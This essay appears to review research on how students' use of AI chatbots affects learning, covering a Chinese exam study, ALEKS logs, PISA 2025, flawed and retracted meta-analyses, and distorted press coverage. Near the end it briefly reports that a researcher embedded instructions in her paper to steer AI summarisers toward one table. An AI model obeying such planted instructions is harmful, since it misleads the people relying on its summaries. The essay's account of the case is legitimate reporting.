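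But some of the start dates are hard to believe. The paper tracks a group of students who reported starting in October 2022, the month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. ChatGPT was never officially available in mainland China, and Doubao, one of the students' favorite tools, came out in August 2023. Yet the estimated loss after five months is largest for the earliest starters, at about 25% in early 2023. Recall errors alone don't explain this, because if these students hadn't begun using AI, something else must have lowered their scores. Perhaps they were thinking of older apps that look up the answer to a photographed homework question, in which case the study is partly about copying in general.

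The same doubt applies to the entrance-exam headlines, because a student who had used AI for two years by June 2025 must have started by June 2023.

A safer estimate comes from students who started using AI around January 2025, when DeepSeek released its R1 model. Capable Chinese chatbots were free by then, and students had to remember only five months back. By June, these students' exam scores had fallen by about 16%. Strömberg and colleagues interpret the smaller loss, down from 25%, as a sign that students or teachers were adapting. It could also mean that the early estimates were wrong.

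### Why students started when they did

A student who falls ill or loses interest in school might turn to AI for help and also do worse on exams. AI would then appear to have caused the lower scores even though it hadn't. Gabriel Demombynes of the World Bank suggests that parents leaving home for work could be another such cause. In parts of China, many parents do this, and their children's results drop sharply.

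Strömberg and colleagues answer that such large falls almost never happen without AI. They found only five non-users whose average exam score dropped by more than 20% within six months. This is most convincing for 2022 and 2023, when few students used AI and most students hit by a shock would have been non-users. Demombynes accepts that shocks can't fully explain the result but thinks they may have added a little to the estimate. I side with the researchers more than he does on this point, because 80% of students took up AI and family crises don't affect that many.

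A more serious rival explanation is a change that most teenagers go through, most obviously getting a smartphone. Most students in the county used AI through an app, so some may have started using it when they got a phone, at the same time as games and videos. A phone without AI wouldn't raise homework scores by 18%, so students were almost certainly using AI to do homework. But the phone could account for part of the drop in exam scores, and the study has no data on phone ownership.

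### An unusually large effect

Demombynes calls the study careful and rigorous, but says an effect of 1.4 SD is "extraordinarily large" by the standards of education research. The effect is also surprising given how little time students saved. Faster homework freed about 2.2 to 2.8 hours a week, only 5% to 6% of their study time, yet exam scores fell by 20%. Strömberg and colleagues suggest three explanations, which are plausible but which the study did not measure: homework is an especially valuable kind of practice, students who outsource weekend homework also outsource smaller weekday tasks, and students who skip practice follow later lessons less well.

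The researchers also point out that the Turkish experiment found a similar loss of 17%, but a low average score inflated that percentage. In standard deviations, the Chinese loss in mathematics was roughly four times as large, at 0.84 compared with about 0.2.

The size of the loss depends on which standard deviation (SD) is used. With the more common single-subject SD, the loss is about 0.7 SD rather than 1.4. Demombynes overlooks this when he compares the 1.4 SD loss with the 0.31 SD gain from AI tutoring in Nigeria, so his comparison makes AI's harm look about twice as large as it should.

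A second problem with the 1.4 is that it could understate the effect. It was calculated using an SD of 14.7 points, which includes exams taken after students had started using AI, when the users' falling scores had widened the spread. Among students with records from September 2022, the SD at that time was only about 10 or 11 points, which would make the same loss close to 2 SD. Since the effect can legitimately be reported as either 0.7 or nearly 2 SD, it is better described in exam points.

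Several details in the paper also need explaining. Strömberg and colleagues report that they repeated the analysis after adding students who had not yet started using AI to the comparison group, and every estimate stayed the same to the second decimal place. Changing the comparison group normally moves an estimate at least slightly, so this check may not have run as intended. In the text, they count five non-users whose scores fell by more than 20%, but in a chart note they count only four cases of a fall of 12% or more, out of about 212,000. The second count should be at least as large as the first, unless the two use different definitions. In the enrollment records, about three-quarters of families have incomes below 1,000 yuan a month (about $140), which doesn't fit a county with that level of output.

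None of this shows the main result is wrong. Adjusting for family background barely changes the estimates, so errors in the income data would have little effect on them. But the study is influential enough that outside researchers should repeat the analysis from the raw records. Strömberg and colleagues published it as a discussion paper of the Centre for Economic Policy Research, a network of economists, and it has not passed peer review. They report no outside funding or conflicts of interest.

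### Did the county's results fall?

If four in five students score much lower on exams because they use AI, the county's average should fall noticeably. Strömberg and colleagues multiply the effect on AI users by their share of all students to calculate that AI lowered the county's average exam score by 3.4% over the two school years to June 2024, and by 9.9% by June 2025. They suggest that school officials were slow to react partly because the early decline was small.

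These falls are calculated from the study's own estimates. Strömberg and colleagues did not compare them with published results for the county, and nobody else can unless the county is named. Their closest check uses exams that all schools in the county share, which students take in grades 9 and 12. AI users lost about 23% on those exams, so differences in difficulty between teachers' own exams can't explain the result.

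The college entrance exam could provide an outside test, because students across the province take the same papers. Researchers could compare the county's average with its neighbors', but its ranking wouldn't change if AI had spread equally fast everywhere. A better test would compare many counties to see whether results fell most where students took up AI fastest.

### Word problems and graphs

An American study reached a similar conclusion without surveying students. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) analyzed ten years of logs from ALEKS, a mathematics platform that more than four million students use each year. It compared word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot and answer within seconds, with graph problems, which require reading a plot and moving objects on the screen and are much harder to hand over to a chatbot. If students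 were using AI, the time they spent on word problems should have fallen relative to graph problems after ChatGPT's release. This is again a difference-in-differences design, but it compares types of problem instead of groups of students.

In 3.2 million records of students at work, time spent on word problems fell over eleven quarters relative to time spent on graph problems. The decline was 31% in high school, 27% in college and 9% in middle school, with no detectable change in grade 5. This pattern fits AI use, since older students do more of their work alone and have easier access to chatbots.

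Many American colleges also use an ALEKS test to place new students in mathematics courses. Some students take it under supervision and others at home. Rismanchian and colleagues used 12.2 million response times from these tests, and a much smaller set of answers, to see whether supervision made a difference.

| Change on word problems relative to graph problems, over eleven quarters | Supervised | Unsupervised |
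|---|---|---|
| Response time | No detectable change | −11.6% |
| Odds of a correct answer | −25% | +85% |

Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A student with an 80% chance of answering correctly has odds of 4 to 1. A 25% drop in the odds brings them to 3 to 1, or a 75% chance. FutureEd's *Math Students May Learn Less Using AI*, a column reprinted from The Hechinger Report, describes the 25% drop as a fall from 80% correct to 60%, but that would reduce the odds by more than 60%.

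The results on speed are strong. They come from millions of records, and the speed-up disappears under supervision. If students had become better at word problems, they would have been faster when supervised too. The earlier trend can't explain the speed-up either, because before ChatGPT, high-school and college students had been getting slightly slower at word problems relative to graph problems.

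The evidence that students learned less is weaker. ALEKS usually adapts its questions to each student, so a change in the share of correct answers could come from a change in the questions. To avoid this, Rismanchian and colleagues used only the one question in thirty that the software assigns at random, which left 6,698 supervised answers. The drop in the odds of a correct answer could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 44%.

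Rismanchian and colleagues argue that only AI can explain why students did worse on supervised word problems and better on unsupervised ones. But the two changes could have different causes. Students who use AI during an unsupervised test will get more answers right whether or not they learned less beforehand. Reading scores have been falling in many countries, and weaker reading would hurt students more on word problems than on graphs even if they had never used AI. If students were reading less well, however, they should also have become slower on supervised word problems. They didn't, which is some evidence for the researchers' explanation.

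The practice records and test results also come from different sets of students, so the study can't show that the students who rushed their practice were the ones who later failed. Rismanchian and colleagues acknowledge this and note that they never observed AI use directly.

Four of the five researchers work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS, and the fifth has been an intern there. The company has an interest in the subject, since ALEKS can't measure what students know if a chatbot answers for them. The study appeared as a preprint in May 2026 and had not passed peer review when the column came out.

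### PISA and 760,000 teenagers

PISA is an international test of 15-year-olds run by the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries. The 2025 round, whose results came out in September 2026, was the first to ask students about AI in detail. It was also the largest so far, with 760,000 students in 91 countries and economies, according to the OECD (2026).

In OECD countries, 46% of students use AI chatbots at least weekly to help them learn, according to the OECD's *PISA 2025 Results (Volume I)*. Students who never or almost never use AI to draft texts for writing assignments scored 509 in science, while those who do so every day or almost every day scored 481, according to The Star's *School students who use AI get worse test scores, OECD warns* (2026). The OECD equates a 28-point gap with about a year and a half of learning. The gap is about 0.3 SD, since PISA's scale originally had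 an SD of 100 points.

The relationship between AI use and scores depends on how students use AI. The OECD chapter *Student school life and beyond* reports that in most countries, students who don't use chatbots for specific schoolwork tasks outperform those who do. Students who use AI weekly for the broader purpose of helping them learn score about the same as non-users. Those who often use AI for learning, and whose schools teach them to judge the quality of its answers, score slightly higher than students who rarely or never use it. But such lessons are more common among students from wealthier families, who tend to score higher anyway.

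These comparisons are between students at one point in time. PISA tests a new sample of teenagers each time, so it has no earlier scores for the same students and can't support a difference-in-differences analysis of individuals. A student who struggles with writing has more reason to let AI draft essays every day, so low scores may lead to heavy use. Elsewhere, stronger students may be keener to use AI. In the Chinese county, students in the top third started using AI two to three months earlier than those in the bottom third.

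PISA's averages over time don't settle the question either. If daily use lowered a student's science score by 28 points, and one student in five used AI that often, the average would fall by about 6 points. Science scores in OECD countries were stable between 2022 and 2025, while AI use was spreading, but something else may have raised them enough to offset such a fall. Reading scores fell by 28 points over the ten years to 2025, but most of that decade came before ChatGPT was released.

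The OECD warned that its results do not prove that AI lowers scores, according to *Conclusiones PISA 2025* (2026), an article in the Chilean online newspaper El Mostrador. The OECD's video summary, *PISA findings on artificial intelligence use, reading skills and learning* (2026), leaves out most of the complications and states that higher-performing students tend to be those who don't use AI. In *PISA 2025 Insights and interpretations* (2026), the OECD advises particular caution with questionnaire results from the United States and Albania.

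### Surveys about critical thinking

Two peer-reviewed surveys from 2025 often appear in arguments about AI and critical thinking, though neither studied schoolchildren. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues asked 319 people who used AI at work to describe specific tasks they had done with it. People with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, while people with more confidence in their own abilities reported more. In *AI Tools in Society*, Michael Gerlich surveyed 666 people in Britain and found that frequent users of AI tools scored lower on critical thinking.

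Participants in both surveys were questioned only once, so the results can't show whether AI use or weaker critical thinking came first. Someone who dislikes checking claims may be more attracted to a tool that answers instantly, and age or education could influence both AI use and critical thinking. Lee's participants also judged their own mental effort. Someone who reports putting less thought into a routine email because AI drafted it is describing cognitive offloading, and may still reason as well as ever about more important tasks.

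People are also poor judges of what AI does to their learning, as the Turkish experiment showed, and they can give false answers even when asked simply whether they use it. Rismanchian and colleagues cite surveys in which American high-school students admitted to cheating about as often after ChatGPT's release as before it, although the ALEKS logs changed sharply over that period. In an earlier study of 70 undergraduates by some of the same researchers, more than half of the students whose work showed clear signs of AI use denied using it. A survey would count those students as non-users. If AI had harmed their learning, their low scores would pull down the non-users' average and make AI look less harmful than it was.

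## Reviews that pool the studies, and a retraction

When dozens of small studies disagree, researchers often use a meta-analysis to pool them into one average effect. The best-known meta-analysis on this subject, by Jin Wang and Wenxiang Fan, reported in May 2025 that ChatGPT greatly improves students' learning. The journal retracted it in April 2026. Other reviews report smaller average effects, and their studies differ so much that an average is a poor guide to what will happen in any particular school.

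### How a meta-analysis turns studies into one number

Researchers first put every result on the same scale. Most use Hedges' g, which expresses an effect in standard deviations, with a slight correction for small samples.

They then decide how much each study counts. Larger studies have smaller standard errors, so the usual weight is 1 divided by the square of the standard error. Here are three invented trials of a chatbot:

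| Trial | Students per group | Effect (g) | Standard error | Weight | Share of weight if the true effect is the same everywhere | Share if true effects vary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 1.20 | 0.32 | 10 | 4% | 28% |
| B | 50 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 25 | 11% | 34% |
| C | 400 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 200 | 85% | 38% |

If all three trials measured the same true effect and differ only by luck, the pooled effect is

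(10 × 1.20 + 25 × 0.60 + 200 × 0.05) / 235 ≈ 0.16.

A plain average would be 0.62, because the smallest trial would count as much as the largest.

Luck alone would hardly ever produce results this far apart, however. The trials probably differed in their lessons, students or tests. Most education researchers therefore use a random-effects model, which also estimates how much the true effects vary between studies. The standard deviation of the true effects, written τ, is about 0.51 in this example. Each trial's weight becomes

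1 / (SE² + τ²),

where SE is its standard error. Since τ² is the same for every trial, the weights move closer together. The pooled effect rises to 0.56, with a margin of error from −0.07 to 1.18, and the trial with 20 students per group now counts almost three-quarters as much as the one with 400.

Neither set of weights accounts for study quality. A large study that let students keep the chatbot during the test would get a large weight, even though it measured assisted performance. Averaging cancels errors that point in different directions but keeps errors that point the same way. If every trial gave the AI group extra lessons, the pooled effect includes the effect of those lessons.

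Publication bias is an error of this kind. Researchers and journals are more likely to publish striking results than dull ones. If trial C had not been published, trials A and B would give a statistically significant pooled effect of 0.85. Small trials make this worse, because their significant results exaggerate the true effect. If those results average 0.8 SD when the true effect is 0.2 SD, pooling a hundred of them still gives 0.8, and the narrow margin of error makes the estimate look reliable.

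Researchers look for missing studies by plotting each study's effect against its standard error. Without bias, small studies scatter widely on both sides of the average. If the small studies with poor results are missing, one side has a gap. Statistical corrections then estimate what the average would have been with those studies included. These corrections assume that missing studies caused the gap, but small trials can also have larger effects for a real reason, such as closer supervision. The corrected average is therefore uncertain, though it is usually a better estimate than the raw one.

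### Wang and Fan

Wang and Fan, of Hangzhou Normal University, published their meta-analysis on May 6, 2025, in *Humanities & Social Sciences Communications*, a peer-reviewed Springer Nature journal. They pooled 51 studies and reported an effect on learning performance of g = 0.867. An effect that large would move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 81st, and is more than eight times the median effect Kraft found in trials of education programs. They also reported effects of about 0.46 on students' perception of their learning and on higher-order thinking.

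According to GovTech (2026), Wang and Fan wrote that "governments could introduce policies to promote the integration of ChatGPT into education" and encouraged secondary schools and universities to use ChatGPT.

After trying for two weeks to resolve the paper's errors with Wang and Fan, Magnus Ingebrigtsen and Marko Lukic of the Arctic University of Norway called for editorial action, including retraction, in a preprint titled *Substantial Errors Invalidate the Conclusion from Wang and Fan (2025) About ChatGPT*. They reported numerous mistakes in the data Wang and Fan had taken from the original studies, as well as inconsistent reporting and faults in the analysis.

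Plagiarism Today's *Study Claiming AI Helps Students Learn Retracted* (2026) summarizes their case that the number of studies was inconsistent and that Wang and Fan had not weighted them properly. Readers could check the most damaging problem in the paper's own forest plot, a chart that lists each study's effect and margin of error. Ingebrigtsen and Lukic concluded from the plot that the pooled effect should have been closer to 0.5 than to 0.867. Poor weighting can easily cause a gap of that size. In the invented example, the plain average is nearly four times the average weighted by precision.

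Even with correct arithmetic, the result would have been unreliable because many of the studies were weak. Ingebrigtsen and Lukic found that Wang and Fan had included a retracted study, mislabeled several others, and used studies that were too small or reported implausibly large effects. Many of the studies also did not rule out other causes of the students' gains.

The researcher Ilkka Tuomi had criticized the paper in a 2025 journal article. He noticed that Wang and Fan had copied the search terms of an earlier meta-analysis by Deng and colleagues, including its spelling mistakes, and that some of the studies came from low-quality and possibly predatory journals. He told 404 Media (*'Nature' Publisher Retracts Paper on the Benefits of ChatGPT in Education*, 2026) that studies done within weeks of ChatGPT's release were unlikely to be good, since a decent study takes months to set up and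 usually a year or more to publish. The Turkish experiment was published more than a year and a half after it took place in the classroom.

Bartoš, Martinková and Wagenmakers (2025) had checked for publication bias six days after the paper came out, in *Adjusting for Publication Bias Reveals No Evidence for the Effect of ChatGPT*. They reanalyzed Wang and Fan's data and found that, after correction, the effects shrank greatly and the evidence for a benefit disappeared. Their corrected estimate was still positive, at 0.37, so "no evidence" means that the data could no longer distinguish a benefit from no effect. The reanalysis is also a preprint, and any errors Wang and Fan made in extracting the data affect the 0.37 as well.

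The journal retracted the paper on April 22, 2026, almost a year after publishing it. The editor wrote in the notice that "discrepancies in the meta-analysis" undermined confidence in the analysis and its conclusions, but did not list them or mention misconduct. Wang and Fan did not respond to the journal's correspondence about the retraction. The version of the notice that 404 Media quoted does not identify who found the problems, but a copy that De Martin posted to a mailing list (*Retraction Note*, 2026) names Ingebrigtsen and Lukic as the first to raise them.

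The retraction means this analysis can't be used as evidence that ChatGPT helps students, though it doesn't show that ChatGPT fails to help them. Strömberg and colleagues still listed the analysis among their meta-studies in their working paper of June 2026, two months after the retraction. Their own estimates come from exam records and don't depend on it, but readers who follow up the reference could mistake the 0.867 for a valid finding.

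### Other averages

Other teams have pooled different sets of studies. Gu and Yan (2025) pooled only 19. Tests for missing studies have little power with so few, so a test that found no sign of them would be only weak evidence that none were missing.

In *LLAMA LIMA*, the most transparent attempt, Strohmaier, Bödefeld and colleagues (2026) repeat their search for studies of generative AI in mathematics every two months and publish each new version. Version 6, from November 2026, covers 37 studies with 6,061 participants and gives an average effect of 0.52, with a plausible range from 0.32 to 0.72. The previous version gave 0.57. The team then added five studies and removed two, one because they had misclassified its control group and the other because it took its data from another group's paper without proper acknowledgment. Most journals have no comparable routine for correcting a meta-analysis.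 *LLAMA LIMA* has not passed peer review.

An effect of 0.52 is still about five times Kraft's median. Strohmaier and colleagues note that it is similar to meta-analytic averages for other methods of teaching mathematics, such as 0.55 for digital media. But those averages may have the same problems as this one, so the similarity is weak support for the estimate. Only 12 of the 37 studies randomly assigned individual students, and their average effect was 0.35. Another eight randomly assigned whole groups, and 17 did not use random assignment. Three studies included a delayed test.

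The studies also had to measure mathematics performance, but the listed criteria don't explicitly require a test taken without AI. *Research Syntheses on AI in Education Offer Limited Educational Insights*, a commentary on recent meta-analyses, calls the choice of outcome measures a key weakness of the whole field.

The variation between studies is at least as informative as the average. Strohmaier and colleagues estimate that the true effects have a standard deviation (τ) of 0.42. If those effects follow a bell curve, about one study in nine tested a use of AI that lowered scores. The average effect was 0.68 where a teacher taught both groups and one also used AI, but only 0.09 where AI replaced the teacher. That difference is plausible, but it comes from comparing separate studies that may differ in other ways, and AI replaced the teacher in only four of them.

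Programmers seem to gain less. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) treats the two outcomes separately. It recalculates the average effect on learning in programming, leaving out a different study each time, and gets results between 0.06 and 0.21. It finds no sign of publication bias.

*Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Learning*, a preprint by František Bartoš and coauthors, pools 1,840 effects from 67 meta-analyses and reports severe publication bias. Correcting for this bias cut the average effect to about a third of its size, or 0.196, with a plausible range for the average of 0 to 0.323. The effect in a new study would probably fall within a far wider range, from −1.5 to 1.9, which includes both large harms and large benefits. The 67 meta-analyses cover older kinds of AI as well as chatbots, but studies from before and after 2023 gave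 similar results.

| Review | What it pooled | Average effect | After correction for publication bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Fan (retracted) | 51 studies of ChatGPT | 0.867 | 0.37, in the reanalysis |
| Strohmaier and colleagues | 37 studies in mathematics | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* | Studies of learning in programming | 0.06 to 0.21 | No change |
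| *Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Learning* | 1,840 effects of AI of all kinds | About 0.6 | 0.196 |

Mathematics stands out in this table, but its corrected average is uncertain. Strohmaier and colleagues found only weak evidence against publication bias, and their corrected average of 0.50 has a plausible range of 0 to 0.72, which is consistent with a true average of 0.2. They also report that Boolzen and colleagues, who pooled studies across science, technology and mathematics in 2026, found an average of only 0.076 after correction.

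Wang and Fan's paper was not the only one with serious problems. For a 2026 preprint, Patrick O'Neill examined 14 peer-reviewed meta-analyses of AI in education. He found serious problems in all of them and judged that none provided a valid basis for its claims. An audit of 14 papers can't establish how common such problems are across the field, but some of the 14 are widely cited.

### Stanford's shortlist of credible studies

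Reviewers can also discard the weak studies and describe the rest without calculating an average. In March 2026, a Stanford University team did this for schools from kindergarten to grade 12, keeping 20 of 818 papers in *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, 2026). In November, Walker, Fesler and colleagues added 32 more.

| | March 2026 review | Added in November 2026 |
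|---|---|---|
| Papers in the collection | 818 | 868 |
| Candidates with a suitable design | 103 | 201 |
| Accepted as strong causal evidence | 20 | 32 |
| Accepted studies of students' AI use in U.S. schools | 0 | 5 |

Both reviews include only randomized trials and quasi-experiments, which compare groups without random assignment. The standards come from the What Works Clearinghouse, a U.S. Department of Education program that rates education research. A language model first scored each candidate paper from 1 to 3 on questions such as whether the groups were similar at the start and whether something other than AI could explain the result. A score of 1 on any question normally excluded a paper. For the March review, the team ignored two of the eight scores, including the one for changes in who remained in each group, because the model scored them too harshly. Researchers then read the remaining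 papers and decided which to include. For the November review, they also read 16 papers that the model had not screened.

The March review covered any kind of AI that met its criteria, so its 20 studies include a 2018 trial of smart glasses for teachers and a 2021 trial of automated essay feedback. By November the rules had changed, and the studies added then all concern generative AI. Many of the accepted studies took place at universities, because the team kept those it considered relevant to schools.

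Whether a study passes this screen depends more on its design than on its size or what it measured. The brain-recording study, with 18 people per group, is among the 52 because it chose at random who used ChatGPT. The list omits the Chinese county study, as well as the Harvard physics trial and the Nigerian after-school program, which both reported gains. The reviews don't explain these absences, but the collection is mainly preprints from one online archive, and Walker and colleagues warn that it may miss papers published elsewhere.

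Their main conclusion is that AI appears more likely to help when students use it to understand material than when it produces the work for them, though neither use helps consistently. This fits the evidence from the Turkish classrooms and Middlebury, but the support for it is weaker than 52 papers might suggest. They cite four new papers on AI producing the work. One tested only 24 programming students, and another, the ALEKS study, never observed AI use. A third is the July version of the Middlebury experiment, whose students chose for themselves how to use ChatGPT.

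The fourth, André Barcaui's trial with 85 Brazilian undergraduates, is stronger. It randomly assigned students to prepare a presentation with or without ChatGPT, and the ChatGPT group scored lower on a surprise test 45 days later. That group also spent 3.2 hours preparing, compared with 5.8 for the other group, so the lower scores may come from studying less.

One new trial goes against the common advice to withhold answers. Cao and colleagues randomly assigned 199 American college students to receive either immediate answers with explanations, or encouragement and hints first. Those who got the answers immediately scored higher on the later test. An explained answer to a question a student has already attempted may work differently from a finished solution to copy, which would reconcile this trial with the Turkish one.

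A review that doesn't average results across studies can make a consistent effect look mixed. Walker and colleagues often call results mixed because some studies found a significant gain and others did not. But small trials usually miss a modest effect, and one trial they list as finding no learning benefit had only 50 participants. Even if AI support helped everyone by 0.2 SD, trials of that size would give mixed results. A careful meta-analysis handles this better because it uses the size of each effect and its margin of error.

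Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm, helped fund the November review, which draws on two trials that Google ran with partners. The team discloses the funding, and its conclusions are unflattering to the industry. For example, the team reports that AI tools built for education don't always outperform general-purpose chatbots.

### Comparing AI with no AI

Ben Williamson, an education researcher at the University of Edinburgh, was among the first to criticize Wang and Fan's paper. In *The Problem With Evidence Production on AI in Education*, published on Code Acts in Education, he argues that the paper's problems begin with the studies it pooled. He objects to "media comparison" studies, which compare students who get a technology with a control group and attribute the difference to the technology. "AI" in such a study might mean a chatbot that writes essays, a tutor that asks questions,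 or a teacher's new lesson plan, so whether AI works is a poor question.

Williamson relies partly on Alyssa Lawson and colleagues, who re-examined the studies in two meta-analyses, including Wang and Fan's. They found that most of the studies did not give the ChatGPT and control groups comparable teaching, so nobody can tell whether students gained from ChatGPT or from the lessons around it. The same objection applied to studies of earlier classroom technologies. *ChatGPT in education*, a preprint on the meta-analysis by Deng and colleagues, traces the objection to an old debate over whether media or teaching methods produce learning.

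The criticism is stronger against a pooled average, which mixes many tools and ways of teaching, than against a single controlled trial. In the NUMI experiment, the AI tutor was the only difference between the groups, so the comparison of AI with no AI had a clear meaning. Williamson also goes too far when he calls the evidence base "completely contaminated" with research that policymakers should not trust, because a bad meta-analysis discredits its own average but not the sound trials it includes.

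Schools have to choose before researchers settle on better questions. Fesler and colleagues write that educators already face "high-stakes choices" about AI with little rigorous evidence. They share part of Williamson's concern, since comparing access with no access reveals little about which design works. But that comparison is the one a principal faces when deciding whether to block a chatbot. The principal needs to know what happens when students can use it as they like, including when they copy from it.

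Williamson's objection has more force for a school considering a purchase. A ministry that could offer extra lessons without AI needs to know which part of a package like the Nigerian program's raises scores, and a trial comparing the whole package with no program can't show that. A ministry that can only buy the AI and lessons together may not need to know.

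## How the findings reached the public

Three of the studies became famous well beyond education research: the brain-recording preprint, Wang and Fan's meta-analysis and the Chinese working paper. Public accounts of each left out some of its qualifications. Journalists and social media users were partly responsible, but several of the best-known exaggerations started in the researchers' own summaries and interviews.

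### From preprint to headline in a week

Kosmyna and colleagues posted the brain-recording study on June 10, 2025. A week later, *Time* magazine published an interview with Kosmyna that other outlets soon quoted. Chow (2025) reported in *ChatGPT May Be Eroding Critical Thinking Skills* that the paper had a small sample and had not passed peer review. The headline still went beyond the evidence, because the study did not test critical thinking.

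Kosmyna told Chow that she hadn't waited for review because she was afraid that within six to eight months some policymaker would decide "let's do GPT kindergarten". She thought that would be "absolutely bad and detrimental". She also called for legislation and said that developing brains are at the highest risk. That may be true, but her experiment can't show it, since all the participants were adults.

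Some later errors stem from the paper's abstract, which states that "over four months" ChatGPT users "consistently underperformed". Each person spent only about an hour in total writing with ChatGPT, but Mello's TechNewsWorld article from the following week, *MIT Study Finds ChatGPT Can Harm Critical Thinking Over Time*, described the study as being about "prolonged use". The website Geeks Around Globe described "heavy use" and reported 140 students instead of 54 participants. A blog post, *Digging into "Your Brain on ChatGPT"*, collected other headlines, including one stating that AI was "already making kids lazy".

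Research on health news suggests that exaggeration often starts in press releases. In a 2014 *BMJ* study, Petroc Sumner and colleagues compared 462 press releases from British universities with the resulting news stories. When a press release overstated cause and effect, 81% of the stories did too, compared with 18% when it didn't. Abstracts and interviews probably influence news stories in a similar way.

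### Where 47% and 55% come from

The claim that ChatGPT reduces brain connectivity by 47% comes from misreading two numbers in the paper. Blaze Media's *MIT studied the effects of using AI on the human brain* credits the claim to the tech writer Alex Vacca, who posted it on X, and reports that neural connections "dropped from 79 to just 42". In the paper, 79 alpha-band connections were stronger in the group without tools, and 42 others were stronger in the ChatGPT group. The second count is 47% smaller than the first, but that difference doesn't measure a reduction in connectivity.

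The same subtraction gives a different "drop" for each rhythm:

| Band | Connections stronger without tools | Connections stronger with ChatGPT | "Drop" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delta | 78 | 31 | 60% |
| Theta | 65 | 29 | 55% |
| Alpha | 79 | 42 | 47% |

The other popular figure, 55%, comes from the paper itself, in which Kosmyna and colleagues wrote that connectivity was "up to" 55% lower with ChatGPT. The figure matches the theta row, but it is unclear whether they calculated it from that row, since the delta row would have given a higher maximum.

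Retellings then changed the meaning of the 55% figure. In the paper, connectivity means how well the signal at one electrode predicts the signal at another. A summary on the blogging site Medium kept the words "up to" but described the result as less "neural communication" in frequencies associated with deep thinking. Juavinett and Hicks saw many posts claiming that the study had found damage to the brain's ability to form new connections. Juavinett explains that forming new connections usually means forming synapses, the junctions between neurons, and that the study did not measure synapses.

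News coverage left out context even for the study's most reliable result. Blaze Media correctly reported that 83% of ChatGPT users struggled to quote from their essays, but didn't mention that most of them could do so in the next session, once they expected the question.

### What the authors asked of the press

The researchers tried to correct the coverage. In *FAQ for "Your Brain on ChatGPT"*, Kosmyna and Hauptmann (2025) answer "No!" to the question of whether chatbots make people dumber, and ask journalists to avoid words such as "stupid", "brain rot", "harm" and "damage". The list grew as the coverage spread, and the version that the software developer Willison (2025) quoted on June 21 did not yet include "passivity" or "trimming". The current version also lists "brain scans" and "terrifying findings". Versions of both phrases appear in the title of the newsletter post *MIT just Published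 the First Brain Scan Study of ChatGPT Users & the Results are Terrifying*.

The objection to "stupid" is fair, because the study didn't measure anything like intelligence. The objection to "harm" is less convincing, since the paper's own title refers to an accumulating debt. Kosmyna's language in interviews also varied. She told Chow that the results of her next study, on programmers, were "even worse". A week later, *Nature* quoted her as saying that the original study could not show "dumbness in the brain".

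Kosmyna and colleagues also name eight outlets whose coverage they did not find sensational, among them Le Monde, CNN, Time and The New York Times. The list is a poor guide to accuracy. Chow's article in *Time* opens by asking whether ChatGPT harms critical thinking, but "harm" is one of the discouraged words and the study didn't test critical thinking. The New York Times also ran a David Brooks column headlined "Are We Really Willing to Become Dumber?", according to AllSides' *Is ChatGPT Hurting Your Brainpower?* (2025). The researchers name only outlets, so they may have had a different New York Times piece in mind.

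The Bulgarian news agency BGNES reported in *Is ChatGPT Making Us Dumber* that the study went viral without the authors promoting it. That may be true of the first few days, but Kosmyna was giving interviews within a week. Her institution, the MIT Media Lab, also celebrated the attention in *Media Lab Brain Study on ChatGPT Sparks Global Media Coverage*, which describes the core finding as a possible effect of "overreliance on AI". The experiment did not compare heavy with moderate use, so it can't identify an effect of overreliance.

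Kosmyna blamed much of the distortion on AI. She told Dataconomy, a technology news site, that AI-generated summaries made up about 90% of the media coverage. The site gives no basis for the number, which would be hard to establish. People did summarize the paper with chatbots, as she had expected. According to Chow, she had added instructions to the text telling language models to read only a particular table, so that their summaries would offer limited insight. This may have exposed some careless readers, but if the instructions worked, they also made the summaries worse.

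### The meta-analysis and its retraction

Wang and Fan's article, by contrast, spread among people who wanted evidence that ChatGPT helps students. It collected about 486,000 views and hundreds of citations. The University of Edinburgh's *Ben Williamson reflects on Springer Nature retracted paper on ChatGPT in education* (2026) notes that people had "copiously cited" it in support of chatbots in education. The view and citation counts overstate how many people believed the result, because they include critics. Bartoš and colleagues, for example, cited the article to show that its result didn't hold up.

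The reanalysis came out six days after Wang and Fan's article, but the retraction took 351 days. Until then, anyone judging the two papers by their official status would have trusted the wrong one, because Wang and Fan's had passed peer review and the reanalysis was a preprint.

News of the retraction depended heavily on one critic. Williamson posted about it on Bluesky and LinkedIn, and two American outlets, Ars Technica and 404 Media, then interviewed him. One version of 404 Media's headline, *'Nature' Retracts Paper on the Benefits of ChatGPT in Education*, mistakenly attributed the retraction to the famous journal *Nature*. Another version correctly attributed it to *Humanities & Social Sciences Communications*, which has the same publisher.

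Retractions usually come after most readers have lost interest in a paper. A 2022 study by Hao Peng and colleagues in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* tracked online attention to 3,851 retracted papers. After publication, these papers had attracted more attention than similar papers that were never retracted. By the time journals retracted them, people had largely stopped discussing the findings and were mainly discussing the retraction. A reader who saw only the original claim was therefore unlikely to see the correction.

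### The Chinese study gets a second release

Strömberg and colleagues circulated their working paper in June 2026, but it was widely shared only in August, after The Economist charted its results. The charts made the gap between homework and exam scores easy to see.

People drew opposite lessons from the findings. The Economist suggested that AI can make learning more productive for students who use it intelligently. Blake Richards, a researcher at Google, argued on social media that AI users did as well as other students or better after accounting for how long they studied. Both relied on comparing students who chose how long to spend on homework, and Strömberg and colleagues warn against treating that comparison as causal. The researchers also think AI lowers scores mainly by letting students skip the work, so accounting for study time removes much of that effect.

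The study also entered an OECD database of news reports about AI "incidents", in which AI has caused harm, and "hazards", in which it could. The entry, titled *Generative AI Use by Students Causes Significant Decline in Academic Performance*, classifies the Chinese finding as an incident because the underlying news article "reports on realized harm due to AI use".

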